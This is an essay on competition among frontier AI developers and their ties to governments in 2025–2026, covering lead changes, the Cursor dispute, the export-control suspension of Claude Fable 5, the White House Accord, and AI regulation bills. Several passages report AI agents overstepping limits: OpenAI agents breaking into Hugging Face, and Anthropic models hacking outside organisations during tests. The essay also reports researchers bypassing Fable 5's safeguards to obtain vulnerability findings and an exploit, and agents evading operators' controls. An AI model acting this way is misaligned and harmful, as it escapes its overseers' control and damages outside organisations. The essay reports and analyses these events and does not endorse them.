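In their explanation, the effect of competition on invention depends on how close the rivals are. When two firms have equally good technology, fierce competition leaves both with little profit, so each has a strong reason to pull ahead. When one firm is far behind, fierce competition reduces what that firm could earn by catching up, so it may stop trying.

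This supports the dynamist reply for OpenAI and Anthropic, because their best models are very close. It is less encouraging for developers further back. The curve doesn't show whether three or five AI firms are enough, because the study measured profit margins, not the number of firms. By that measure, a developer that spends more than it earns would appear to face intense competition even if it had no rivals. Patents would also miss much of what AI companies discover, since the companies keep many of their methods secret. The pattern doesn't hold everywhere, either. When Aamir Hashmi repeated the study with American manufacturers in 2013, he found a mildly negative relationship between competition and innovation.

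### How often the lead changes hands

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests of AI models into one score. OpenAI's GPT-4 led it for about a year after its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and the lead changed 17 times between then and June 2026. The median stay at the top was about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

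These figures overstate how often one company beat another. In Epoch AI's list of record-setting models, ten of the 17 changes moved the lead from one firm to another. In the other seven, OpenAI replaced its own model. If we count firms instead of models, a stay at the top lasted about twelve weeks on average. The top scores are also so close that some of the changes may not be real. Google's Gemini 3 Pro took the lead in November 2025 with 153.4 points, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro took it back 23 days later with 154.7, but the confidence interval for each score is more than nine points wide.

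Still, ten changes in just over two years is a lot. In *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI*, the economist Brad DeLong concludes that AI is not a winner-take-all market if the top model's advantage over the rest has really shrunk from 26% to 6%. Percentages of this index don't mean much, because it has no natural zero. But the narrowing seems real, since Claude Fable 5 was within half a point of GPT-5.5 Pro in June 2026.

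All 17 changes took place among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, and Epoch AI puts the smallest gap at four months. Meta came fairly close in April 2026, when its Muse Spark roughly matched OpenAI's best model from the previous December.

Two newcomers have nevertheless reached the front or come close. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and it took the lead within three years. Musk founded xAI in 2023, and its Grok 4 scored 147.1 in July 2025, the same as a model OpenAI had released three months earlier. By April 2026 xAI had fallen back, and its Grok 4.3 Beta scored 148.9 while GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3. A lack of compute doesn't seem to explain this, since Grok 4 used more than seven times as much training compute as GPT-5, according to Epoch AI's admittedly speculative estimates.

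Falling prices also suggest rivalry. OpenAI charged $30 per million input tokens (fragments of words) for GPT-4 at its launch, but only $2.50 by August 2024 for GPT-4o, a better model. However, improved chips and methods would have lowered costs even without competitors, and a monopolist might have passed on some of the savings. Falling prices are therefore weaker evidence of rivalry than changes in which firm leads.

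Investors still back new laboratories. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, raised about $2 billion for Thinking Machines Lab in 2025. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, had raised about $3 billion for Safe Superintelligence by April 2025. These sums are large for start-ups, but Murati's $2 billion would have covered less than seven weeks of OpenAI's reported cloud spending in 2025. Neither laboratory had led Epoch AI's index by June 2026.

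OpenAI, Anthropic and Google clearly threaten one another. There is much less evidence that they have to fear a newcomer without a billionaire founder, famous researchers or a cloud company behind it. Anthropic also entered when training runs were far cheaper. If costs keep roughly tripling each year, its success in 2024 may be weak evidence about the chances of a company founded today.

### Several firms, one recipe

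Rivalry can also make firms more alike. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Google and Anthropic built their own within months. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI's release, compared with 6 points for models without reasoning.

A dynamist should welcome firms copying each other up to a point, because a decentralised system learns by copying what works. But the leading firms now all train large neural networks on enormous amounts of text and then use trial and error to improve the models' reasoning. If this approach has a serious limitation, they may all run into it.

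A simple example shows how much this could matter. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a given recipe can solve some problem at all. If it can, each firm that uses it has a 40% chance of finding the solution. When five firms use the same recipe, the chance that at least one succeeds is

0.5 × (1 − 0.6⁵) ≈ 46%

More firms could never raise this above 50%. But if the five firms use five unrelated recipes, each has a 20% chance, and the chance that at least one succeeds is

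1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

The number of different approaches to building AI can matter more than the number of firms. Frequent changes of leader may discourage variety, because a company that expects to lose first place in seven weeks has more reason to improve its current methods than to spend five years on an idea that will probably fail. Large firms can afford to do both, but outsiders can't easily tell how much they spend on unusual ideas because much of their research is secret.

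### When suppliers decide what customers may build

Customers can add variety that the leading developers lack, but only if the developers let them. The Anthropic policy that Konwinski criticised came with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The original system card, a technical document released with the model, described measures, hidden from users, to make Claude less effective at helping with frontier language models. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) preserved the wording. The measures covered requests about tasks such as designing AI chips or building the systems that train a model across many computers. Anthropic could rewrite a user's request or alter the model's internal workings. It estimated that the measures would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

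Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives a safety reason, expressing concern about speeding up other developers who may not have adequate safeguards. It also notes that the company's terms of service already forbid customers to use Claude to develop competing models. But a company worried about competitors could adopt the same policy, so it is hard to judge the motive from the outside.

Researchers objected strongly. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5* reports that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the secrecy "shockingly hostile". Within two days Anthropic apologised and said it would make the measures visible. In a statement that Willison reproduces, the company explained that visible safeguards take longer to build because users can probe them for weaknesses. It had chosen hidden ones to release the model quickly with few false alarms.

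After the reversal, the restriction remained but was no longer secret. When Anthropic's software flags a request in the chat app, an older model (Claude Opus 4.8 at the time of release) answers instead, and the app tells the user. API customers get a refusal with a reason, unless they have arranged for another model to take over.

The difference matters to a dynamist. Postrel allows a firm to set restrictive rules as long as its customers can go elsewhere, and customers who see a refusal know when to leave. A researcher who unknowingly gets worse help may wrongly conclude that her idea has failed, and so may everyone who hears about the experiment. The small share of traffic is not very reassuring, because it includes the people most likely to build a rival to Claude. Switching to OpenAI may not free them completely, since it also forbids customers to use its models' output to develop competing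 models.

Konwinski objects to the secrecy, but he thinks the real problem is that Anthropic "assumed the decision was theirs to make". He warns of a "permissioned frontier" where researchers need a few companies' approval to do advanced work. He adds that safety depends on correcting errors, which requires many people who can look for them. His argument resembles Rosenberg's condition that investors should lack the power to stop others from proving them wrong. Anthropic can refuse others one of the best tools for building a better model, although it can't stop them from building one.

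Cursor's dispute with OpenAI is a less clear example. In August 2026 SpaceX, which had merged with xAI, completed its purchase of Cursor for $60 billion in shares. Fortune (2026) reported that SpaceX wanted a coding product to compete with OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, and was already training a model with Cursor.

OpenAI announced on 28 August that it would stop supplying Cursor on 12 November and would not provide any new models before then. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) explains that the contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership. OpenAI said it could not trust SpaceX to follow its terms, because Twitter had broken a contract with it after Musk bought the company, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. It also said its forthcoming Astra model required greater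 accountability.

The cutoff never took effect. OpenAI extended access when the deadline came, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the editor, by then called Grok Build, would get the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. OpenAI said the agreement contained stronger protections for its models and their output, but did not explain why it had changed its mind. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* relays unconfirmed guesses from TechCrunch, including that OpenAI wanted more revenue before going public.

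By the time of the dispute, Cursor belonged to one of the most valuable companies in America, so the case is a poor example of a large firm crushing a start-up. Cursor's choice of suppliers also protected it well. Its co-founder Michael Truell said OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of its users' traffic, according to The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models* (2026). International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models* explains that users could also have kept access to OpenAI's models by paying OpenAI directly or going through a cloud company.

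A start-up that relied on a single supplier would have been in much more trouble. Truell said Cursor had trusted OpenAI's platform to be "neutral infrastructure", but a supplier that also sells a rival product has reasons not to be neutral. Even if a supplier never uses its right to cancel, that right can make a start-up less valuable to any buyer the supplier dislikes. Under Postrel's third rule, commitments should last, but Cursor's users spent three months not knowing which models they would have.

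### Centralised systems and new technology

The economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey thinks history gives a broader reason to worry about concentration. In *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise* (2025), he argues that centralised systems are good at exploiting technology that people already understand but bad at exploring what they don't. Managers can set targets, coordinate suppliers and gradually remove waste when a technology is known, but nobody knows which targets to set for a new one, so many people have to try different things.

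Frey begins with the Soviet Union, which put the first satellite and the first man into space but collapsed as the computer revolution took off. It ran its electronics industry from Zelenograd, a planned city near Moscow, and couldn't match Silicon Valley's many independent companies. In Western Europe, French planning and Italian state-owned firms helped their countries catch up after the war but hindered growth once it depended on new inventions. Southern Europe stagnated during the computer revolution.

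Japan also excelled at refinement. By 1980 its car workers were 17% more productive than American ones, and about two-thirds of Japanese research and development went into improving processes. Growth stalled when the most important innovations moved to software. In Frey's view, the United States did better partly because antitrust policy opened its markets to new companies. The government pressed IBM to sell software separately from its computers and later broke up the telephone monopoly AT&T.

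The Soviet case is better evidence about a single government AI project than about today's industry, because Soviet planners could prevent anyone from competing with them, whereas OpenAI could not stop Anthropic from taking its customers. Japan is a harder case for the dynamist reply. Toyota, Nissan and Honda competed fiercely, but rivalry among large firms did not guarantee Japan a lead in the next technology. However, Japan also suffered a financial crash in the early 1990s, and Frey's handful of countries differed in too many ways for us to attribute their fortunes to centralisation alone.

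The AI industry resembles Frey's successful examples in one respect, the movement of employees between companies. Frey contrasts Silicon Valley with Route 128, a more hierarchical group of technology companies around Boston. He also criticises contracts that stop employees from joining competitors, because employees take unwritten knowledge with them when they move. California does not enforce most such contracts. Anthropic, Thinking Machines Lab and Safe Superintelligence all had founders who had left OpenAI.

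Frey's evidence about AI is already out of date. He noted that language models grew 10,000-fold between 2019 and 2024 but still scored only about 5% on ARC, a test of unfamiliar visual puzzles, while a leaner method passed 20%. In December 2024, an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored above 75% on the original test. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs it, verified a score of 97.5% for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. Frey was probably right that scale alone was not enough, since much of the improvement came from reasoning models. But one of the largest developers came up with the reasoning approach, and that is hard to reconcile with the idea that concentrated industries are bad at exploring new methods.

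Frey and Postrel disagree most clearly about antitrust. Postrel expected competitors to weaken Microsoft faster than lawyers could, while Frey credits government action with making room for competitors. His position still fits dynamism, because he wants governments to protect competition without protecting particular firms. He also opposes regulation that favours established companies, such as licences that newcomers struggle to get.

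Frey uses China as an example of how political favour can replace competition. The Chinese government increasingly directs licences, credit and contracts to large companies it considers reliable, and officials chase crude targets such as the number of patents. Frey finds that the most innovative firms, including DeepSeek, tend to lack strong political connections. The law gives these firms little protection if the government turns against them.

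## How are the leading developers tied to governments?

Frey worries that political favour can replace competition in China, and the same worry applies to the leading American developers. A government may buy their models, supply them with land, power or capital, decide whether they can release a model, or work with them against another state. A dynamist need not object to these ties in principle, but a firm that depends on official favour has to please officials as well as customers, and officials may want things that have little to do with a better product.

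### Four kinds of tie

The US government is a large customer of the leading developers. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic later refused to supply a version of its model without safeguards against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. In February 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). An ordinary customer who dislikes a seller's terms can only stop buying, but the designation also kept the Pentagon's partners from using Anthropic's products, so the company lost other customers too.

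Government purchasing can also influence the models that other customers get. Akin's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025) describes an order that requires federal agencies to buy only language models that prioritize accuracy, objectivity and ideological neutrality. Making separate models for different customers is expensive, so a developer may adjust its ordinary product to satisfy whoever judges neutrality.

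The state can also provide land, power or capital. An order issued on the same day in July 2025 sped up federal approval of AI data centres, opened federal land to them and offered loans, grants or tax incentives to qualifying projects. A company could qualify by committing at least $500 million, or by persuading one of several cabinet secretaries to designate its project. Such designations let officials favour particular companies.

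A government acts as a gatekeeper when it decides whether a developer may release a model or keep selling it. In June 2026, a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 three days after release. Gatekeeping matters most to a dynamist because it can stop an experiment before customers have judged it.

Finally, the American government treats the leading developers as partners in its rivalry with China. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for vigilance against foreign adversaries who exploit American AI, according to Skadden's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025), and an accompanying order set up a programme to promote American AI abroad. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, accused the Chinese start-up Moonshot of improperly distilling American models and illegally acquiring Nvidia's best chips. The Straits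 Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reports that Moonshot's new Kimi K3 model had just shaken investors' confidence in America's lead. If the accusations are true, Kratsios was objecting to cheating. But American developers also stood to gain commercially from them, and a government that sees a firm as a national asset may be reluctant to let a better competitor beat it.

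Governments can also become dependent on developers. Metcalf (2025), in *Trump 2.0 Runs on Tech Accelerationism*, argues that whoever controls a government's technical systems will control what it does and whom it serves. He also thinks accelerationists share a plan to escape democratic politics, but he infers this largely from the writings of a few prominent men who disagree about a lot. The narrower worry about dependence is more plausible, although the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic suggests that officials still have considerable power over their suppliers.

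### The June order

In April 2026 Anthropic warned that its Mythos model was very good at finding software vulnerabilities, and strictly limited its release. The Trump administration then drafted an order on testing such models before release. Trump cancelled a signing event on 21 May because he disliked the text. He told reporters that America was leading China and that he didn't want to get in the way of that lead, as Fortune (2026) reported. He signed a revised order on 2 June without a ceremony.

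The main change was a shorter period of early access for the government. The May draft allowed up to 90 days, some industry officials wanted 14, and the signed order allowed up to 30, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). During that period, the government can examine a model before the developer gives it to other trusted partners.

The executive order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to create a classified test of models' advanced cyber capabilities, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026). The agencies also had to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model", and design a framework for developers to volunteer such models for review. The order expressly ruled out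 licences, preclearance and permits, according to Alston & Bird (2026). Its opening section attributes American leadership partly to the refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation" (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026).

A dynamist should prefer this to licensing. But Postrel wants rules that people can understand, and a newcomer can't easily plan around a classified threshold. Outsiders also can't check whether officials apply it evenly.

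### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to everyone. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners working on computer defence. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the voluntary order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell an individual company confidentially that it now needs a licence for certain exports.

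The letter required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees, could use either model anywhere in the world. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for all users. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the licence requirement the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

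Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He relied on two legal powers, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.
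- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets the department demand a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries.

These powers probably do not stretch so far. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that using cloud software remotely was not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user of Fable sends a question and gets an answer without seeing the model's weights or code. Commerce could reply that customers can distil a model from its answers. But the regulations already exempt object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, from the rule on sharing technology with foreigners inside the United States, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The essay also calls it odd that Lutnick used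 a provision about particular countries to restrict people from every country.

The process was also unusual. In a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), members of Congress asked whether Commerce had carried out the interagency review and public notice that they believed the law required. S&P Global (2026) reported that Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

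The evidence behind the order came from Amazon, which supplies much of Anthropic's computing power. Amazon's researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could write the same exploit. Anthropic is not a neutral judge, but if its tests were sound, the government had withdrawn Fable 5 for something that competitors' models could also do.

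On 26 June Commerce let around 100 organisations use Mythos 5 again. The NSA had lost access to Mythos under the order, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026). Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Fortune reported that Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests.

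Anthropic made several concessions. It promised the government earlier access to important models and "a significant compute allocation" for testing and research. It also trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but interrupts more harmless requests during routine coding. Customers got a slightly less useful product because officials had demanded a safer one. That may have been a reasonable tradeoff, but customers had no say in it, and the government had never published its reasons.

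Just Security reports, without endorsing it, a suspicion that the administration was punishing Anthropic for its dispute with the Pentagon. There is little evidence for this. Anthropic was also not the only firm under pressure, since on 26 June another developer limited a new release to a small group of partners at the government's request. Still, such a request is harder to refuse when officials have just forced a competitor to withdraw its best model.

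### A private meeting and a public accord

On 4 August White House officials met privately with staff from leading technology companies to review the testing framework. According to anonymous sources quoted in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026), it would focus on the best models from American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic and exclude open-weight ones. *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the administration finalised the framework that month but had still not published it in September. Start-ups that were not at the meeting therefore could not read rules they might later have to follow.

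Companies complained that the government was improvising, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an independent regulator modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers help regulate their own industry. The Straits Times reports that AI companies would have a significant say over safety reviews. Bessent's plan might make the process more predictable, but established firms would help judge products from firms that want to replace them.

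The next step was a public promise. On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. They agreed to four layers of control, described in Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026):

1. Internal controls monitor models during training and use, and prevent them from hacking or otherwise gaining unintended access to computer systems.
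2. An internal team checks that the controls work and fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor assesses them.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the process.

The accord has no enforcement mechanism. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised "tremendous self-policing". According to Basu's summary in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026), the terms were to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

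The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. These meetings make sense for safety, since one careless company can harm everyone, but they also give the leaders a chance to coordinate. Crowell & Moring notes that plaintiffs had already filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for rules that create an anti-competitive "moat". He has also opened an investigation into several of the leading developers, so cooperating with the White House has not protected them from scrutiny.

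On 4 October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its other leaders include Ferguson and Scott Kupor, a former managing partner of Andreessen's firm a16z. The force had 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. That month federal agencies also issued ten voluntary practices for responding to incidents in which AI agents evade their operators' controls during training or testing, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

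The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November. The task force coordinates prosecutions and civil cases involving AI, and advises on proposals that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation", according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). The same officials may therefore both protect a company's technology from foreign theft and investigate the company itself.

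In early December the administration and the six companies agreed that each company would form its internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December 2026. Each would also have minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027 and aim to have its board committee review compliance by the same date, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The deadlines make it easier to see whether a company meets its commitments, but they add no penalty for missing them.

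Good relations with one administration may become a liability under another. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) argues that the companies still need Trump for government contracts, but the Democratic majorities elected in November are likely to investigate their dealings with him. The money and attention a firm spends on managing both parties don't benefit its customers.

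### Andreessen's claim about Biden officials

In December 2024 Andreessen told the journalist Bari Weiss on her podcast that Biden officials had warned him against funding AI start-ups. In his paraphrase, they expected the AI industry to consist of two or three big companies working closely with the government, which would protect them from competition and control what they did. This would be stasis in Postrel's sense. Andreessen gave this prospect as a reason for supporting Trump.

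Ben Buchanan, Biden's former special adviser on AI, defended the administration in a March 2025 interview with the journalist Ezra Klein. He pointed out that Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had a substantial section on competition, and that guidance on government purchases encouraged agencies to use a variety of suppliers.

The public record mostly supports Buchanan. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* lists competition among the order's aims. Fifteen companies had made voluntary safety commitments to Biden by the end of 2023, and Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024, according to the White House (2024). An administration that wanted only two or three companies would have had little reason to recruit so many. An official may still have said what Andreessen remembers. Toner's account of safety advocates who hoped for a single leading project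 shows that such ideas circulated in Washington and beyond. But a remark in a private meeting is much weaker evidence of policy than an order the president signed.

Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and his administration was much friendlier to acceleration. Even so, by late 2026 the government was working closely with a very small group of companies. Apart from Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, the accord's signatories are the same five companies that use the most compute to train frontier models. Officials privately reviewed an unpublished framework with leading firms, and one letter cut off customers' access to a model worldwide. Biden's administration did nothing similar.

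The current situation only partly resembles Andreessen's account. The leading developers have a close relationship with the government, which has gained some of the control he described, under an administration that had campaigned against both. But Trump's officials have not told investors to avoid AI start-ups or promised the leaders protection from domestic competition, and newcomers are free to ignore the accord. The government probably became more involved because the models changed. Once Mythos could find and exploit vulnerabilities better than most human experts, national security officials had a reason to get involved, whatever the president thought about regulation. Accelerationists therefore can't rely on a friendly government to stay out of frontier AI.

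### China's arrangement

In China, a developer can publish its model weights and still depend on the state. Zhipu, a Beijing company known for its open-weight GLM models, raised more than 1 billion yuan (about $137 million) in March 2025 from investors that included funds backed by the city of Hangzhou. Investment companies owned by the cities of Zhuhai and Chengdu put in more money the same month. Several Chinese cities also subsidise computing time for AI start-ups. Since August 2023, the central government has generally required developers to pass a security assessment and register before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public.

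Developers depend on governments to varying degrees. DeepSeek, which Frey describes as politically unconnected, grew out of a private hedge fund. Moonshot reportedly uses about 20,000 Nvidia chips provided by Alibaba, a private company.

Open weights make users less dependent on the developer, because nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. A programmer in Nairobi who has downloaded one of Zhipu's GLM models can keep using it whatever officials in Beijing later decide. Those officials can still influence what Zhipu trains next and whether it publishes the result.

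### The case for close ties

In July 2026 many OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and Anthropic also disclosed that its models had hacked outside organisations during tests. A government would struggle to judge such dangers if it saw a model only after the public did. Developers in turn need to know about foreign spies and criminals, and intelligence agencies are often the ones that find them.

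Voluntary arrangements are also less burdensome than licensing. A start-up can legally stay out of the testing programme, but if a licence were required, it would have to close or wait until it got one. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told a conference in August that a regulatory regime would strangle innovation and be "obsolete 48 hours after" it emerged. He was exaggerating, but a rule written for today's models may well fit next year's badly.

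The Fable 5 case weakens this defence. A developer may decline to give the government early access, but it knows that Commerce can withdraw a model within days on contested legal grounds. Just Security adds that without broader safety rules, the department may have no tool except private orders to individual companies. Anthropic drew a similar lesson and asked for a transparent process and strong regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers. A dynamist might agree, because a newcomer can plan around a published rule and challenge it in court. But a large company may not want the rule set at a level that a newcomer could meet.

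The defenders' best evidence is historical. In the early 1960s, American military and space programmes bought nearly all the integrated circuits made, yet competition flourished. The Pentagon often required a second supplier for a component, so the original maker had to share its designs with a competitor. Young firms got contracts along with established ones. The Defense Department also paid for the network that became the internet, without choosing which companies could do business on it. These are good precedents for the state as customer and provider but weaker ones for the state as gatekeeper, because the officials who bought those early chips seldom decided whether a manufacturer could sell its newest one to the American public.

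## Does accelerationist policy help challengers or incumbents?

A policy can make AI advance faster and also make the leading firms harder to displace. A dynamist therefore has to ask whether it makes entry and independent experiment easier for newcomers relative to those firms. If a government halved every developer's electricity bill, AI would probably advance faster. But a laboratory that uses a thousand times as much power as its challenger would save a thousand times as much money, which it could spend on staying ahead. Free computing time for outside researchers might speed AI up less but do more for dynamism.

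The answer may also differ between layers of the industry. A law can help a start-up that sells accounting software without helping one that wants to train a frontier model.

### The case against regulation

Accelerationists think their programme helps challengers because regulation favours big firms. Suppose a law costs every AI company $2 million a year in lawyers, tests and paperwork. A start-up with revenue of $10 million would spend a fifth of it on compliance, while a company with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.01%. The large company may even profit from the law. If the law drives out start-ups that would have taken $20 million of its sales, and half of those sales are profit, it gains $10 million and spends $2 million, leaving it $8 million better off.

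In 1983, the economist Bruce Yandle used the phrase "bootleggers and Baptists" to describe an alliance between people who support a regulation on moral grounds and people who profit from it. Baptists in the American South wanted liquor stores closed on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers wanted the same law because it gave them the day's customers. Andreessen applied the idea to AI in his June 2023 essay. In his version, the Baptists sincerely fear AI, and the bootleggers are executives who want the government to protect them from start-ups and open-source competition.

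Andreessen and Horowitz (2024), in *The Little Tech Agenda*, turned this into a political programme for start-ups, which they call "Little Tech". They argue that successful start-ups become dominant and then lobby for rules that newer ones can't meet, to "pull the rope ladder up behind them". They blame such rules for expensive housing, schooling and health care, and for slow productivity growth, but don't try to separate the effects of regulation from many other possible causes. Matt Perault, who runs AI policy at a16z, told Lawfare, more narrowly, that compliance costs affect large and small companies differently.

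Perault's point is hard to dispute when a rule applies to everyone. But AI rules may not apply to everyone, and complying with them may not cost enough to determine who can compete.

### What happened after Europe's privacy law

Some of the best evidence comes from another industry. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on 25 May 2018, limits what companies may do with personal data and allows fines of up to 4% of a firm's worldwide revenue. *Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) studied the GDPR's effect on the companies that supply websites with advertising, visitor statistics and similar services. These suppliers are easy to observe because a visitor's browser contacts their servers as the page loads.

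The researchers listed the 2,000 most popular sites in each EU country, the United States, Canada and the world. They visited the sites through a connection that appeared to be in France and recorded which suppliers the browser contacted. They successfully scanned 27,303 sites, first in the two days before the deadline and then 13 more times until December.

Within a week of the deadline, the average number of suppliers per site fell about 15%, from 14.5 to 12.4. Most sites kept the big suppliers. Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's, and dropped one, kept Google's 98.9% of the time. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index for all suppliers rose 17%, from 146 to 171, and the index for advertising rose from 348 to 436. Without Google and Facebook, the overall index would have fallen slightly.

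Most of the effect had faded by the end of 2018, when the overall index was back where it had started. Among the four largest kinds of service, only advertising was still more concentrated than before, by about 6%.

Johnson and colleagues had no clean control group, because even websites outside Europe changed how they treated European visitors. They therefore trust the first week's figures more than December's, which the industry's ordinary growth could have distorted. Regulators also issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020, so some websites may have gone back to their old suppliers once they saw no penalties. *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data*, by Batikas, Bechtold and colleagues, supports the short-run finding. It followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months and also found that concentration rose.

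Fixed compliance costs don't explain the 17% very well. Small suppliers lost business within days because their customers dropped them. A website that shares data with a careless supplier may break the law itself, so a well-known supplier looks safer. Something similar could happen in AI if hospitals became liable for mistakes made by the models they use. A hospital worried about liability might choose OpenAI over a start-up with a better model. A law that only requires developers to publish safety plans gives customers much less reason to switch.

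The study can't show what regulation would do to a market with five leading laboratories. Even at its peak, the suppliers' overall concentration index was less than a tenth of the level at which American agencies call a market highly concentrated. GDPR also binds both small and large firms, whereas recent AI bills mostly bind only large ones.

### Who the new AI rules would bind

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft Great American AI Act. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the bill's main duties would apply to companies that develop the most powerful models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, disclose their risk assessments before releasing a model, and hire licensed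 auditors every six months. They could face fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation.

The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* gives the same revenue threshold for "large" developers under California's law. The Illinois legislature passed a similar law, SB 315, which differs from California's and New York's mainly in requiring independent audits, according to IAPP's *A View from DC*.

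A threshold makes the fixed-cost argument much weaker. If the audits and paperwork cost $10 million a year, the smallest company subject to the June draft's main duties would pay about 2% of its revenue. Andreessen and Horowitz could reply that legislators may lower the threshold later, which is possible, but that is an objection to a future law and not to the June draft.

The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, replaced the single revenue line with three tiers. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), they work as follows:

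- Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations must publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the government about serious safety incidents.
- A developer that has also taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years must publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit.
- Above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending over the same period, a developer must also hire a licensed organisation to assess continuously whether its precautions are adequate.

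A start-up that had spent $2 billion and earned $100 million a year would be exempt from the main duties in the June draft but not from those in the July bill. Still, a company with that much money can afford a yearly audit.

The lowest tier could cover smaller companies. An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second, so 10²⁶ calculations take about 70 million chip-hours, or $140 million at $2 an hour. That cost will fall as chips improve. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) counts the computing in the original training run, so it is also unclear whether the tier includes a start-up that only modifies another developer's frontier model. The bill lets the Commerce Department raise the thresholds but not lower them.

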